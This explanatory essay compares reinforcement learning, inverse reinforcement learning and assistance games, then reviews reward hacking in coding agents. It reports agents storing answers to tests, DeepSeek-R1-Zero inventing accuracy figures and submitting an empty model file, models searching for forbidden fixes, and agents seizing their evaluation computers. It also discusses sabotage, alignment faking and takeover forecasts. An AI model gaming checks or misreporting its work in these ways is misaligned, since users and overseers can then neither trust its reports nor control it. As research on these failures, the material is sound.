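# Choosing between reinforcement learning, inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

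## What each method must be given and what it finds

Reinforcement learning, inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games are three ways to build a machine that acts for people, and they differ in where the machine's goal comes from. In reinforcement learning (RL), a designer writes the goal as a function that scores what happens, and the machine looks for behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine watches people act and infers what they seem to be maximising. In an assistance game, the goal remains a person's own, and the machine helps that person while still unsure what they want.

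People often use two related methods alongside these three or instead of them. Behaviour cloning trains a machine to copy recorded human actions, whatever their purpose. In learning from comparisons, people see two pieces of behaviour and say which is better. All five methods use the same mathematical terms to describe a task.

### Environment, policy, reward, belief

The common description is the Markov decision process. Its environment consists of a set of states $S$ that the system can be in, a set of actions $A$, and a rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For a delivery robot, a state could be a position on a map and an action could be a step north. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything about the past that matters.

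A reward function $R(s,a)$ attaches a number to each action in each state. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly with probabilities. What counts is the total over time, which Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, write for a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s_0$ as

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right].$$

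The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state.

Many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. If every reward is zero, all policies are optimal, including whichever one a person follows. This is harmless for a designer who starts with a reward and wants a policy, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer a reward from a policy.

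A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, $(s_0,a_0),(s_1,a_1),\dots$, by someone doing the task. It contains what the person did and where, and no reasons. To reason about the reasons, a system needs a belief. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the designer does not know about the reward, and let $b(\theta)$ be the probability the system gives to each possibility. When the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

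$$b^{+}(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta).$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the human model, an assumption about how likely a person with goal $\theta$ is to take each action. Goals that made the observed action likely gain weight. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses the importance of $\pi_H$, because the same action can move the belief by different amounts depending on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with other goals. For example, if someone walks round every flower bed out of habit, seeing them walk round one is no evidence of whether they care about flowers.

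A system with a wrong belief about $\theta$ loses reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls this loss regret and defines it as the reward a robot would collect if it knew the true $\theta$, minus the reward it collects with the $\theta$ it inferred.

### Where the methods came from

RL suits tasks that already have a reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a program can surpass the best human players by playing against itself. Nobody has a ready-made reward function for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

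One way round the gap is behaviour cloning, which copies people by adjusting the policy to give their recorded actions the highest probability it can. It needs only demonstrations. In the 1980s the ALVINN project at Carnegie Mellon University used it to train a neural network with only five hidden units to steer a vehicle from camera images. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts this among the field's first successes. But when the trained policy drives by itself, a small error takes it slightly off the demonstrator's path, where it has less to copy and errs again. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls this covariate shift. One remedy is to let the learner act and then have the expert label the states it reached, which works as long as the expert remains available.

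Gammelli and colleagues also describe how copying an expert's actions leaves out the preferences behind them. If an expert demonstrates good routes across a city, a cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no guidance for junctions the expert never passed. A system that infers the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets that weren't in the demonstrations.

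IRL aims at that second kind of knowledge. Control theorists had studied how to infer an objective from behaviour since Rudolf Kalman's work in 1964. Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in a short 1998 paper, partly to model human and animal behaviour. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the central argument for the method, that a reward function transfers better than a policy. A slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still specifies what is worth having.

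*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for the problem. It characterised all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal and found that there are many, which has remained a difficulty for the field. To choose among them, it used a heuristic that picks the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) applied inverse reinforcement learning to skills such as driving, where an expert can do the task but would struggle to write down how to weigh one consideration against another.

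Economists had meanwhile been solving much the same problem under another name, and one of their examples shows why inferring a reward is useful. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over the years. Records of past purchases therefore could not show directly what Danes would buy under a low tax, and a model that copied those purchases could not have predicted it. Rawat and Rust describe a model that instead estimated car owners' preferences from the records and then computed what would happen under tax rates the country had never tried.

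Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised two objections to IRL as a way to build helpful machines. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward it infers from a person's morning behaviour will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead. The second, harder objection is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently while a machine watches, which is a poor way to teach it. A person who wants to teach would explain, point out the spare supplies and let the robot try. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore proposed the assistance game, in which human and robot share one reward that only the human knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) also credits the idea to Alan Fern and colleagues, whose 2014 "hidden-goal" model had a machine help someone whose aim it could not see. Fern's group treated the person as part of the environment,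 whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player with reasons to teach.

Learning from human comparisons became established in 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on non-experts' choices between pairs of short clips of their behavior (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*).

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) sorts methods of this kind by what the designer must supply: an environment, a reward, demonstrations or preferences. The division below adds assistance games.

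| Method | What it takes as given | What has to be true | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | An environment to try out or simulate; a reward function | The best policy for that reward is the behaviour people want | A policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations; an environment, usually with known dynamics; a general form for the reward | The demonstrators act optimally, or nearly so, for some reward | A reward function |
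| Assistance game | A shared environment; a set of possible rewards and a starting belief over them; a human model | The person knows the reward and acts on it roughly as the human model predicts | A policy that depends on the state and the current belief |
| Behaviour cloning | Demonstrations | The recorded actions are worth copying, and new situations resemble the recorded ones | A policy |
| Learning from comparisons | Pairs of behaviours with a person's choice between them; an environment that produces the behaviours | The choices reflect one underlying reward | A reward model, a learned stand-in for the true reward |

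The last column matters most for a designer. IRL and comparisons return only a reward, so someone still has to run RL or a planner on it to get a policy. Both methods therefore need an environment, as RL does, and IRL is more an alternative to writing the reward by hand than an alternative to RL. In practice the two stages often alternate, with each new estimate of the reward used to find a policy before the estimate is improved. Of the five methods, only behaviour cloning can do without an environment.

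### A robot and a flower bed

A delivery robot has to get from a garden gate to the front door. It can cross a flower bed or go round, which takes $d$ extra minutes. Crossing damages the flowers, and the owner minds the damage as much as a delay of $c$ minutes. The robot should cross if $c$ is smaller than $d$ and go round if $c$ is larger. It can measure $d$, but only the owner knows $c$.

Suppose the designer writes a reward that subtracts a point for every minute and leaves the flowers out. RL finds the best policy for that reward, which crosses the bed every time, even to save ten seconds. The learning worked, but by leaving the flowers out, the designer had set $c$ to zero, probably without noticing.

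Suppose the robot has no written reward, only a recording of the owner taking a detour of 3 extra minutes. Behaviour cloning copies the detour, which is correct at that bed, but the recording contains no action to copy for a bed where the detour takes 8 minutes. IRL can also infer that $c$ is at least 3, if the owner chose well. But costs of 3, 5 or 500 minutes would all explain the detour, and a hundred more recordings at the same bed would not narrow the range. Researchers call this a problem of identifiability, meaning that the observed behaviour is not enough to single out one reward function.

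The robot can use the partial answer once it is expressed as a belief about $c$. Suppose the designer starts by treating every value of $c$ from 0 to 12 minutes as equally likely, with a mean of 6. The detour rules out values below 3, so the belief becomes uniform from 3 to 12, with a mean of 7.5.

Both ends of that range depend on assumptions that may be wrong. The lower end depends on the human model. Under a model in which the owner picks the better route only nine times in ten, there is still about a 3.6% chance that $c$ is below 3, and the mean falls to about 7.3. The upper end comes only from the designer's initial opinion. If the designer had started with a range of 0 to 20, the same recording would have left a belief from 3 to 20 with a mean of 11.5.

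This difference determines whether the robot crosses the bed with the 8-minute detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with no further chance to learn should act as if the mean of its belief were the truth. With a mean of 7.5, the robot expects crossing to be as bad as 7.5 minutes of walking, so it crosses. With a mean of 11.5, it takes the detour. The owner did the same thing in both versions, so the robot's choice depended on the designer's guess about the top of the range.

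A robot that could first learn the true $c$ would do better. The chance that $c$ lies below 8 is 5/9, and in those cases the robot crosses at an average cost of 5.5. In the other 4/9 it goes round and pays 8. The expected cost is

$$\tfrac{5}{9}\times 5.5 + \tfrac{4}{9}\times 8 \approx 6.61,$$

so a question to the owner is worth up to $7.5 - 6.61 = 0.89$ minutes. The same number is the expected regret of the robot that crosses without asking. If an interruption bothers the owner more than 0.89 minutes of delay would, the robot should keep quiet and cross.

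To gain the full 0.89, the robot only needs to learn whether $c$ is above or below 8, which it can do with one question: "shall I cross, or take 8 minutes longer?" At the original bed, where the detour takes 3 minutes, a question is worth nothing because every cost the robot still considers possible favours going round. Questions are worth most, about 1.1 minutes, where the detour takes 7.5 minutes and the robot is indifferent between crossing and going round.

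A robot that weighs such questions while it works is in a small assistance game. The owner does not give the robot $c$, and the robot's actions depend on its location and current beliefs.

An algorithm can learn a reward in the same order as in the garden, from demonstrations first and then from comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) argues that good demonstrations are hard to get from people operating robots, and that learning from comparisons is slow because each one gives only a yes or a no about a function with many continuous parameters. Its algorithm, DemPref, uses demonstrations to rule out most of the possible rewards and comparisons to choose among the rest. In numerical experiments, it needed considerably less data than a standard method that used only comparisons. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse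 Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), describes the belief formed from demonstrations as informative but imprecise, which also fits the estimate of "somewhere between 3 and 12" in the garden.

### Four questions before choosing

The garden example had a known layout, a single owner and one unknown number. Real systems are rarely that simple, and which method suits them depends largely on the answers to four questions.

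1. Can the system practise in a simulator, or try things out for real without doing harm?
2. Can anyone write a reward whose best policy is the behaviour people want?
3. Can people show good behaviour, or only recognise it?
4. Does the goal vary from user to user, or change during use?

RL needs practice, usually a lot of it. Gammelli and colleagues advise considering RL over imitation where experience is easy to collect, as it is with a good simulator, and point to robots working close to people as a case where exploration can be dangerous. Optimisation favours whatever scores well, so a policy trained in a simulator can look excellent there because it exploits the simulator's errors.

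The second question is deliberately worded to require only that the reward rank the wanted behaviour highest once a capable optimiser has tried everything else. The reward doesn't have to be true, complete or on any particular scale. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer could award +1 for actions that bring its speed closer to that of the car ahead, and −1 for actions that do the opposite. This sounds sensible, but it leaves out the distance to the car ahead and the gap in front of the car behind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. Scoring highly without doing what anyone wanted is called reward hacking. The designer of such a reward would have answered yes to the second question, so a confident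 yes is weak evidence that a reward will produce the wanted behaviour.

People are less able to demonstrate good behaviour than they think. The Stanford lecture notes *Imitation Learning* cite an experiment in which people demonstrated good driving in a simulator and afterwards judged their own driving too aggressive. Machines with many joints are also hard to demonstrate on, because few people can steer all the joints at once. In both cases, the same people may still be able to tell a good performance from a bad one, which is all that comparisons require. Flawed demonstrations also harm some methods more than others. Rawat and Rust note that IRL depends on the assumption that the recorded actions were optimal, whereas imitation does not. Imitation copies a driver's bad habit, but IRL can mistake the habit for something the driver wants and carry it over to new roads.

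The fourth question separates chess, where every player wants the same thing, from a household, where the next owner may not care about flowers. A reward written or inferred once suits tasks like chess. Even the original assistance game keeps the person's $\theta$ fixed throughout, and only newer versions, such as the one in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), let it change from round to round. The system can also cause the change. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that IRL infers a reward from behaviour in existing surroundings, and that the reward may stop applying once the machine has altered them.

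*The Specification Trap* also raises a deeper objection. An assistance game can represent doubt about which reward a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, a machine has no exchange rate between them to discover. In the garden, $c$ would not exist. The objection matters little there, because the robot must take one path or the other and the owner can at least say which. It becomes more serious as the machine takes on decisions the owner has never faced and could not settle by stating an exchange rate.

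The usual rule of thumb is to write the reward if possible, infer it if people can show the task, and leave it with the person if neither is safe. This is reasonable, but the garden example gives grounds for doubting each part. The designer could write a reward, but it counted only minutes. The owner could show the task, but the recording still left the robot guessing at the one bed where guessing mattered. Leaving the goal with the owner saved at most 0.89 minutes, and only if the owner knew the answer. Under the rule, the designer also picks one source for the goal, although DemPref did better with two. Judging the rule outside the garden requires evidence from systems that people have built.

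## Training against a checker in Go, mathematics and programming

The board game Go provides the best support for the advice to write the reward if possible. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever ends up with more of the board wins. A short program can score any finished game, and the score only needs to show who won. Even professionals didn't know what the best moves were.

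Developers now also use RL with a reward that a machine can check to train systems that do mathematics and write software. The check covers less of what people want in these fields than it does in Go. A program can verify an answer or a proof, but it can't verify that the result settles the question someone meant to ask. It can also run tests on software, but the tests cover only some of what the software is for.

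### Go without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to defeat a world champion at Go. Its engineers first trained a neural network to predict human experts' moves, which is behaviour cloning, and then improved the network by RL. The version that beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016 took several months to train. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, starting from random play.

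AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability $p$ for each move and a number $v$, between −1 and 1, that estimates who will win. Training repeats three steps.

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 lines of play from the current position. Each simulation prefers moves that have turned out well so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search adds that estimate to the average of every move that led there. Good moves collect more visits, and the visit counts become a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$.
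2. **Value.** The program picks its moves from $\pi$ and plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. **Policy update.** Training adjusts the network so that $p$ moves towards $\pi$ and $v$ moves towards $z$. It does so by reducing

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the error in predicting the winner, and the second is the error in predicting the search's choices. The third keeps the network's weights $w$ small so that the network doesn't memorise games.

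The loop works because search usually finds much stronger moves than the network's first guess. AlphaGo Zero trains the network to copy those moves, so the next search starts from better guesses and becomes stronger too. In effect, the network clones a demonstrator, itself with time to look ahead, that improves along with it.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0, using 4 specialised chips while its opponent used 48.

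Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on a large collection of human games. That network chose the same move as a professional 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. It also played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. The self-taught network was better at judging who would win from a given position, which helps to explain why it overtook the other. Its error in predicting the winners of professional games was 0.177, against 0.207 for the network trained on human games.

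AlphaGo Master was a harder opponent. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but began from human games, and it had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Master also kept some handcrafted features from the older programs, which may account for part of the gap. It was already far beyond human level, so starting from human games had not limited it to that level. The network that only copied human moves is better evidence that demonstrations limit a system.

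Silver and colleagues suggest that expert data may limit how well a system can perform. Cloning can have this effect because it rewards a policy for matching the expert, so any improvement on the expert counts as an error. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. Training a network to match professionals would have penalized those variations. Inverse reinforcement learning had nothing to add, since the reward was already known. When the score is exact and practice is easy to generate, demonstrations can at most speed up early learning.

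Even in Go, DeepMind had to choose the reward. Human players often stop before every boundary on the board is settled and agree on the rest, which leaves a program with no well-defined score. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero under the stricter Tromp-Taylor rules, but played its matches under Chinese rules. It won easily, so training under different rules did no visible harm.

### Mathematics with an answer key

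A mathematics problem with a known numerical answer gives a score almost as clear as the result of a Go game. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, documents what training on such problems can do. The training started with a language model that had only learned to continue text. For each mathematics question, the model wrote out its reasoning and put its final answer in a fixed place, where a program compared it with the key. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. A second reward of equal weight encouraged the model to keep its reasoning separate from its answer. Researchers use the term "verifiable rewards" for rewards that a program computes by rule.

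The model produced 16 responses to each question, and the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scored each response against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The right answers then get an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. Training therefore needs questions that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

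DeepSeek showed this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, no worked examples before RL because it hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model discovered. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. When the model answered each question repeatedly and took a majority vote, it reached 86.7%. Its responses also grew longer and included more checking of earlier steps, although it was not directly rewarded for either.

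DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this training because it had observed that they were open to reward hacking in large-scale RL, and because retraining them would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. Over-optimising against reward models is a familiar problem in chat assistants. When DeepSeek later needed reward models for helpfulness and safety, it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

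An answer key takes no account of whether anyone can read the working. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same starting point, alternating between training on examples and RL. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for each stage:

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Following precise instructions, IF-Eval (%) | Preferred in general chat, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
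|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: RL against rules only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1: thousands of readable worked examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2: RL on reasoning added | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3: broader examples added | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, finished: RL with rules and reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

After training on worked examples alone, the model was 19 points behind R1-Zero at competition mathematics and 25 points ahead at following instructions. As in Go, training on examples did worse than RL where the score was exact, but here it also did better where no rule measured what people wanted. The comparison is a little unfair to demonstrations, since DeepSeek attributes the weak mathematics to how few examples it used. Even the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, with 78.8% against 88.1%.

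DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can read. People had to make that decision because a checker only tests whether an answer is correct.

The answer key also covers only the final answer, so a bad argument that happens to reach the right number earns full reward. Many theorems have no final number to compare. Proof checkers such as Lean address both problems. A person or program writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the checker checks whether every step follows, so an invalid argument fails even if it sounds persuasive.

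The checker starts from the formal statement, though, and someone has to write that. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes exactly two apart, such as 11 and 13. The formal version requires that, for every number $n$, there are primes $p$ and $q$ above $n$ that differ by at most 2, but it doesn't require $p$ and $q$ to be different. Any prime above $n$ paired with itself satisfies this condition, so Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is enough. The checker correctly accepts that proof, even though it doesn't show that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart.

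A person who knows the subject can catch a badly stated theorem by reading a single line, which is far easier than checking a long proof. But a system in training may face a vast number of machine-written statements, and nobody reads them all. The badly stated theorems are also likely to be among the easiest to prove, so the system may collect reward from them early.

Even with this gap, AI has progressed very fast in mathematics. Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2017 experiments on learning from comparisons, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that AI's advances in mathematics that October had surpassed those of the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Easy and reliable checking is probably one reason.

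### Programs that pass their tests

Verifiable rewards are now the main way to train AI systems that write software. In the setup that *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes, each training task contains a copy of a real software project, a description of something to fix or add, and a set of hidden tests. The system gets the reward if the tests pass. The method scales well because no person has to judge the result.

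Tests check only a sample of what a program does, and anything they miss has a weight of zero in the reward, as the flowers did in the garden. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests for each feature separately, while a second, hidden set of tests combined the features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables or group some rows, and a hidden test might do both in one query. The specification required everything in the hidden tests, so a program that met it would pass both sets.

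Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but they did much worse on the hidden tests, especially on big projects. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced 2,900 lines that mostly stored the answers to the visible tests.

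That compiler is plainly reward hacking, but many of the other failures may not be. A program whose parts work separately and break together can also come from an honest attempt at something too hard, and we can't tell from the gap which happened. The result is much the same for a user who sees only that the tests passed. The difference matters to a designer, though, because a more capable agent would fix honest failures but might only get better at gaming the tests.

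### How often agents take the shortcut

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolates cheating by altering the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. Agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short algorithm puzzles with one wrong result, it passed only 2.9%. Because GPT-5 had no honest way to pass, these figures are weak evidence of how often it would cheat in ordinary work.

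*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested that more directly. Thirteen models worked on tasks such as cleaning data or speeding up a program. Each task had an honest solution, but the setup also allowed shortcuts, as many real test setups do. Thaman logged every command and counted the runs in which a model took a shortcut. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train a small model and report its accuracy. Instead, it made up plausible figures and submitted an empty file as the model, and the automatic check accepted both. In its written reasoning, R1-Zero described this as producing a valid submission in the time available.

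R1-Zero's rate is especially informative because DeepSeek built another model, DeepSeek-V3, on the same base. DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples and took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, models with a heavier emphasis on RL for reasoning also took more shortcuts than the companies' other models. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that heavy training against checkers encourages shortcuts.

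The models in both studies are old by late 2026. In November, Gui published results for nine newer ones on 20 hard tasks that had not appeared in any public benchmark. The models could read the project but not change it, and Gui had cut off the network and removed every copy of the later, official fix. Even so, every model except Claude Opus 4.8 looked for that fix, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The searches clustered on the hardest tasks. Gui regarded Opus 4.8's only flagged behaviour as normal engineering.

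Gui thinks the models learned the shortcut in training environments where the answer was accidentally accessible. This is plausible, but Gui studied finished models and could not see how they were trained. Gui also counted attempts, all of which failed, and left out OpenAI's models for technical reasons.

These percentages can't be compared to find a trend, because each study counts something different. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls current methods of measuring reward hacking underdeveloped and notes that they often rely on language models to read an agent's reasoning afterwards. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, such models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42–65% on larger projects.

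### Do better models cheat less?

A reward that works with today's model may fail with the next one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine slightly wrong rewards for four simulated environments and trained agents of different abilities on each. In one environment, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway. People wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks let the cars merge. Agents with larger networks stopped them on the ramp, because merging slowed the many cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed but left the drivers on the ramp stuck.

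In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell abruptly. The flawed and true rewards mostly agreed beforehand, so a designer who compared them on ordinary behaviour would have seen little wrong. The true reward did not fall in the other four cases, but good results from a weaker agent are still poor evidence that a flawed reward will work for a more capable one.

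Results from coding agents seem to conflict. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero. One possible explanation is that more capable models find both the shortcut and the honest solution more easily.

Thaman's results on harder tasks support this. The tasks required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts, and all 13 models cheated more on them. R1-Zero's cheating rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%, which is too small a change to mean much alone. In longer chains of tasks, the sharpest rise came at the first step whose result the agent could not check for itself. A stronger model may therefore cheat less on the tasks people give it now, but start cheating again when they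 give it harder ones.

### What reduces it

Instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but their effect varies. On short puzzles with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and report any test that conflicted with the specification. On larger projects, a similar change only cut the rate from 66% to 54%. Giving the model a way to hand these projects back to a person cut it further, from 54% to 9%. This option made far less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

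Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but it also lowered performance on honest tasks, because agents use tests to find their mistakes. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored performance on honest tasks, but some agents still cheated by writing code that recognised particular tests and returned the expected answers.

The most encouraging result came from changing the environment. Thaman moved grading material out of reach, protected the files that affected the score and checked intermediate steps. Shortcuts fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). These are ordinary precautions that most public benchmarks could adopt.

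However, all of these measurements come from finished models. A developer also needs to know what a model learns when it trains for months against the improved check. It might never develop the habit of looking for shortcuts, or it might learn to find only the ones that the check still misses.

### Does it spread?

A model that games a programming test is a nuisance, but it would be much more serious if the habit carried over to other behaviour. Several experiments from 2025 suggest that it can, and Thaman summarises three of them. In one, Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of insecure code given to users without warning, and the model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. In another, Taylor and colleagues trained models on harmless reward hacks, and the models went on to exploit new kinds of reward and sometimes did unrelated harmful things.

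In both of those experiments, researchers trained models directly on bad examples they had chosen. The third experiment, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, is closer to how developers build coding agents. Their model learned to hack rewards during RL on programming tasks. In some tests afterwards, it also deceived people, pretended to share its developers' aims and took actions resembling sabotage. Some countermeasures reduced these effects. Bad behaviour can therefore spread beyond the training task under some conditions, but we don't know how often ordinary training meets them.

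Christiano's warning in November 2026 is based on this kind of evidence. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) introduces and reproduces the lectures, in which Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no longer stop them. In this account, training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and deceive people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. No available fix is reliable yet.

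Christiano's main example is an OpenAI security test in which AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks the incident included most of the stages of a takeover attempt, but says the agents did not escalate to treating people as obstacles or wanting full control.

Christiano's forecast depends on how fast companies build AI. If they built it as fast as they could, the odds would be roughly even, but Christiano hopes the real figure is much lower because they won't. These numbers don't come from a model. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called both figures personal judgements.

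The coding studies support the early part of this argument better than the end. Agents look for shortcuts when work gets hard, and when one shortcut is blocked they try another. In Gui's study, models that found nothing in the project's history went on to search the rest of the machine. But no one has measured whether pursuing a high score leads agents to pursue control over people. The Claude models with cheating rates near zero are some evidence against the argument, since they show that training can suppress cheating on ordinary tasks. That evidence is weaker if those models only stopped cheating in ways that show up in logs. Thaman treats the reported rates as lower bounds because logs may miss some cheating.

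### The case for better checkers

For software, the alternatives to written rewards are not obviously safer. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because they were easier to exploit than rules, and *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. Programs, by contrast, can be run against tests, and every improvement in the tests narrows the gap between what earns reward and what the user wants.

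Good evidence supports three improvements. Developers can keep grading material where the agent cannot reach it, test features together as well as separately, and let an agent report that a task is broken without losing reward. The third matters because an agent rewarded only for passing tests gets nothing for an honest report. Better tests cost money and take time. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering in early 2025 because evaluating each attempt took too long.

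Hidden tests also stop being informative once a developer adds them to the reward, because agents start to optimise for them too. The developer then needs a new hidden set to know whether the programs work. The gap between scores on the training tests and the hidden tests is probably the most useful number a team can track, since a rising score on the training tests can mean either progress or hacking.

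Tests cannot measure everything people want from software. For example, a program should be easy for the next engineer to understand, and it should not solve today's problem in a way that makes next year's harder. A designer who wants a system to take these goals into account has to specify how much each one matters, and people make surprising errors when they try.

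## Thirty experts write a reward function

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people trained in RL to write a reward function for a very small task. The task had an exact true score, so the researchers could check whether maximising each reward function would produce the right behaviour. Just over half of the functions failed this check.

### Food, water and four numbers

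The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in the way. An agent has 200 steps, and on each one it can move a square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food, and only when the agent is not thirsty. Drinking at the water ends thirst, but the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and its true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

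The participants only had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | $a$ | $b$ |
| Not hungry | $c$ | $d$ |

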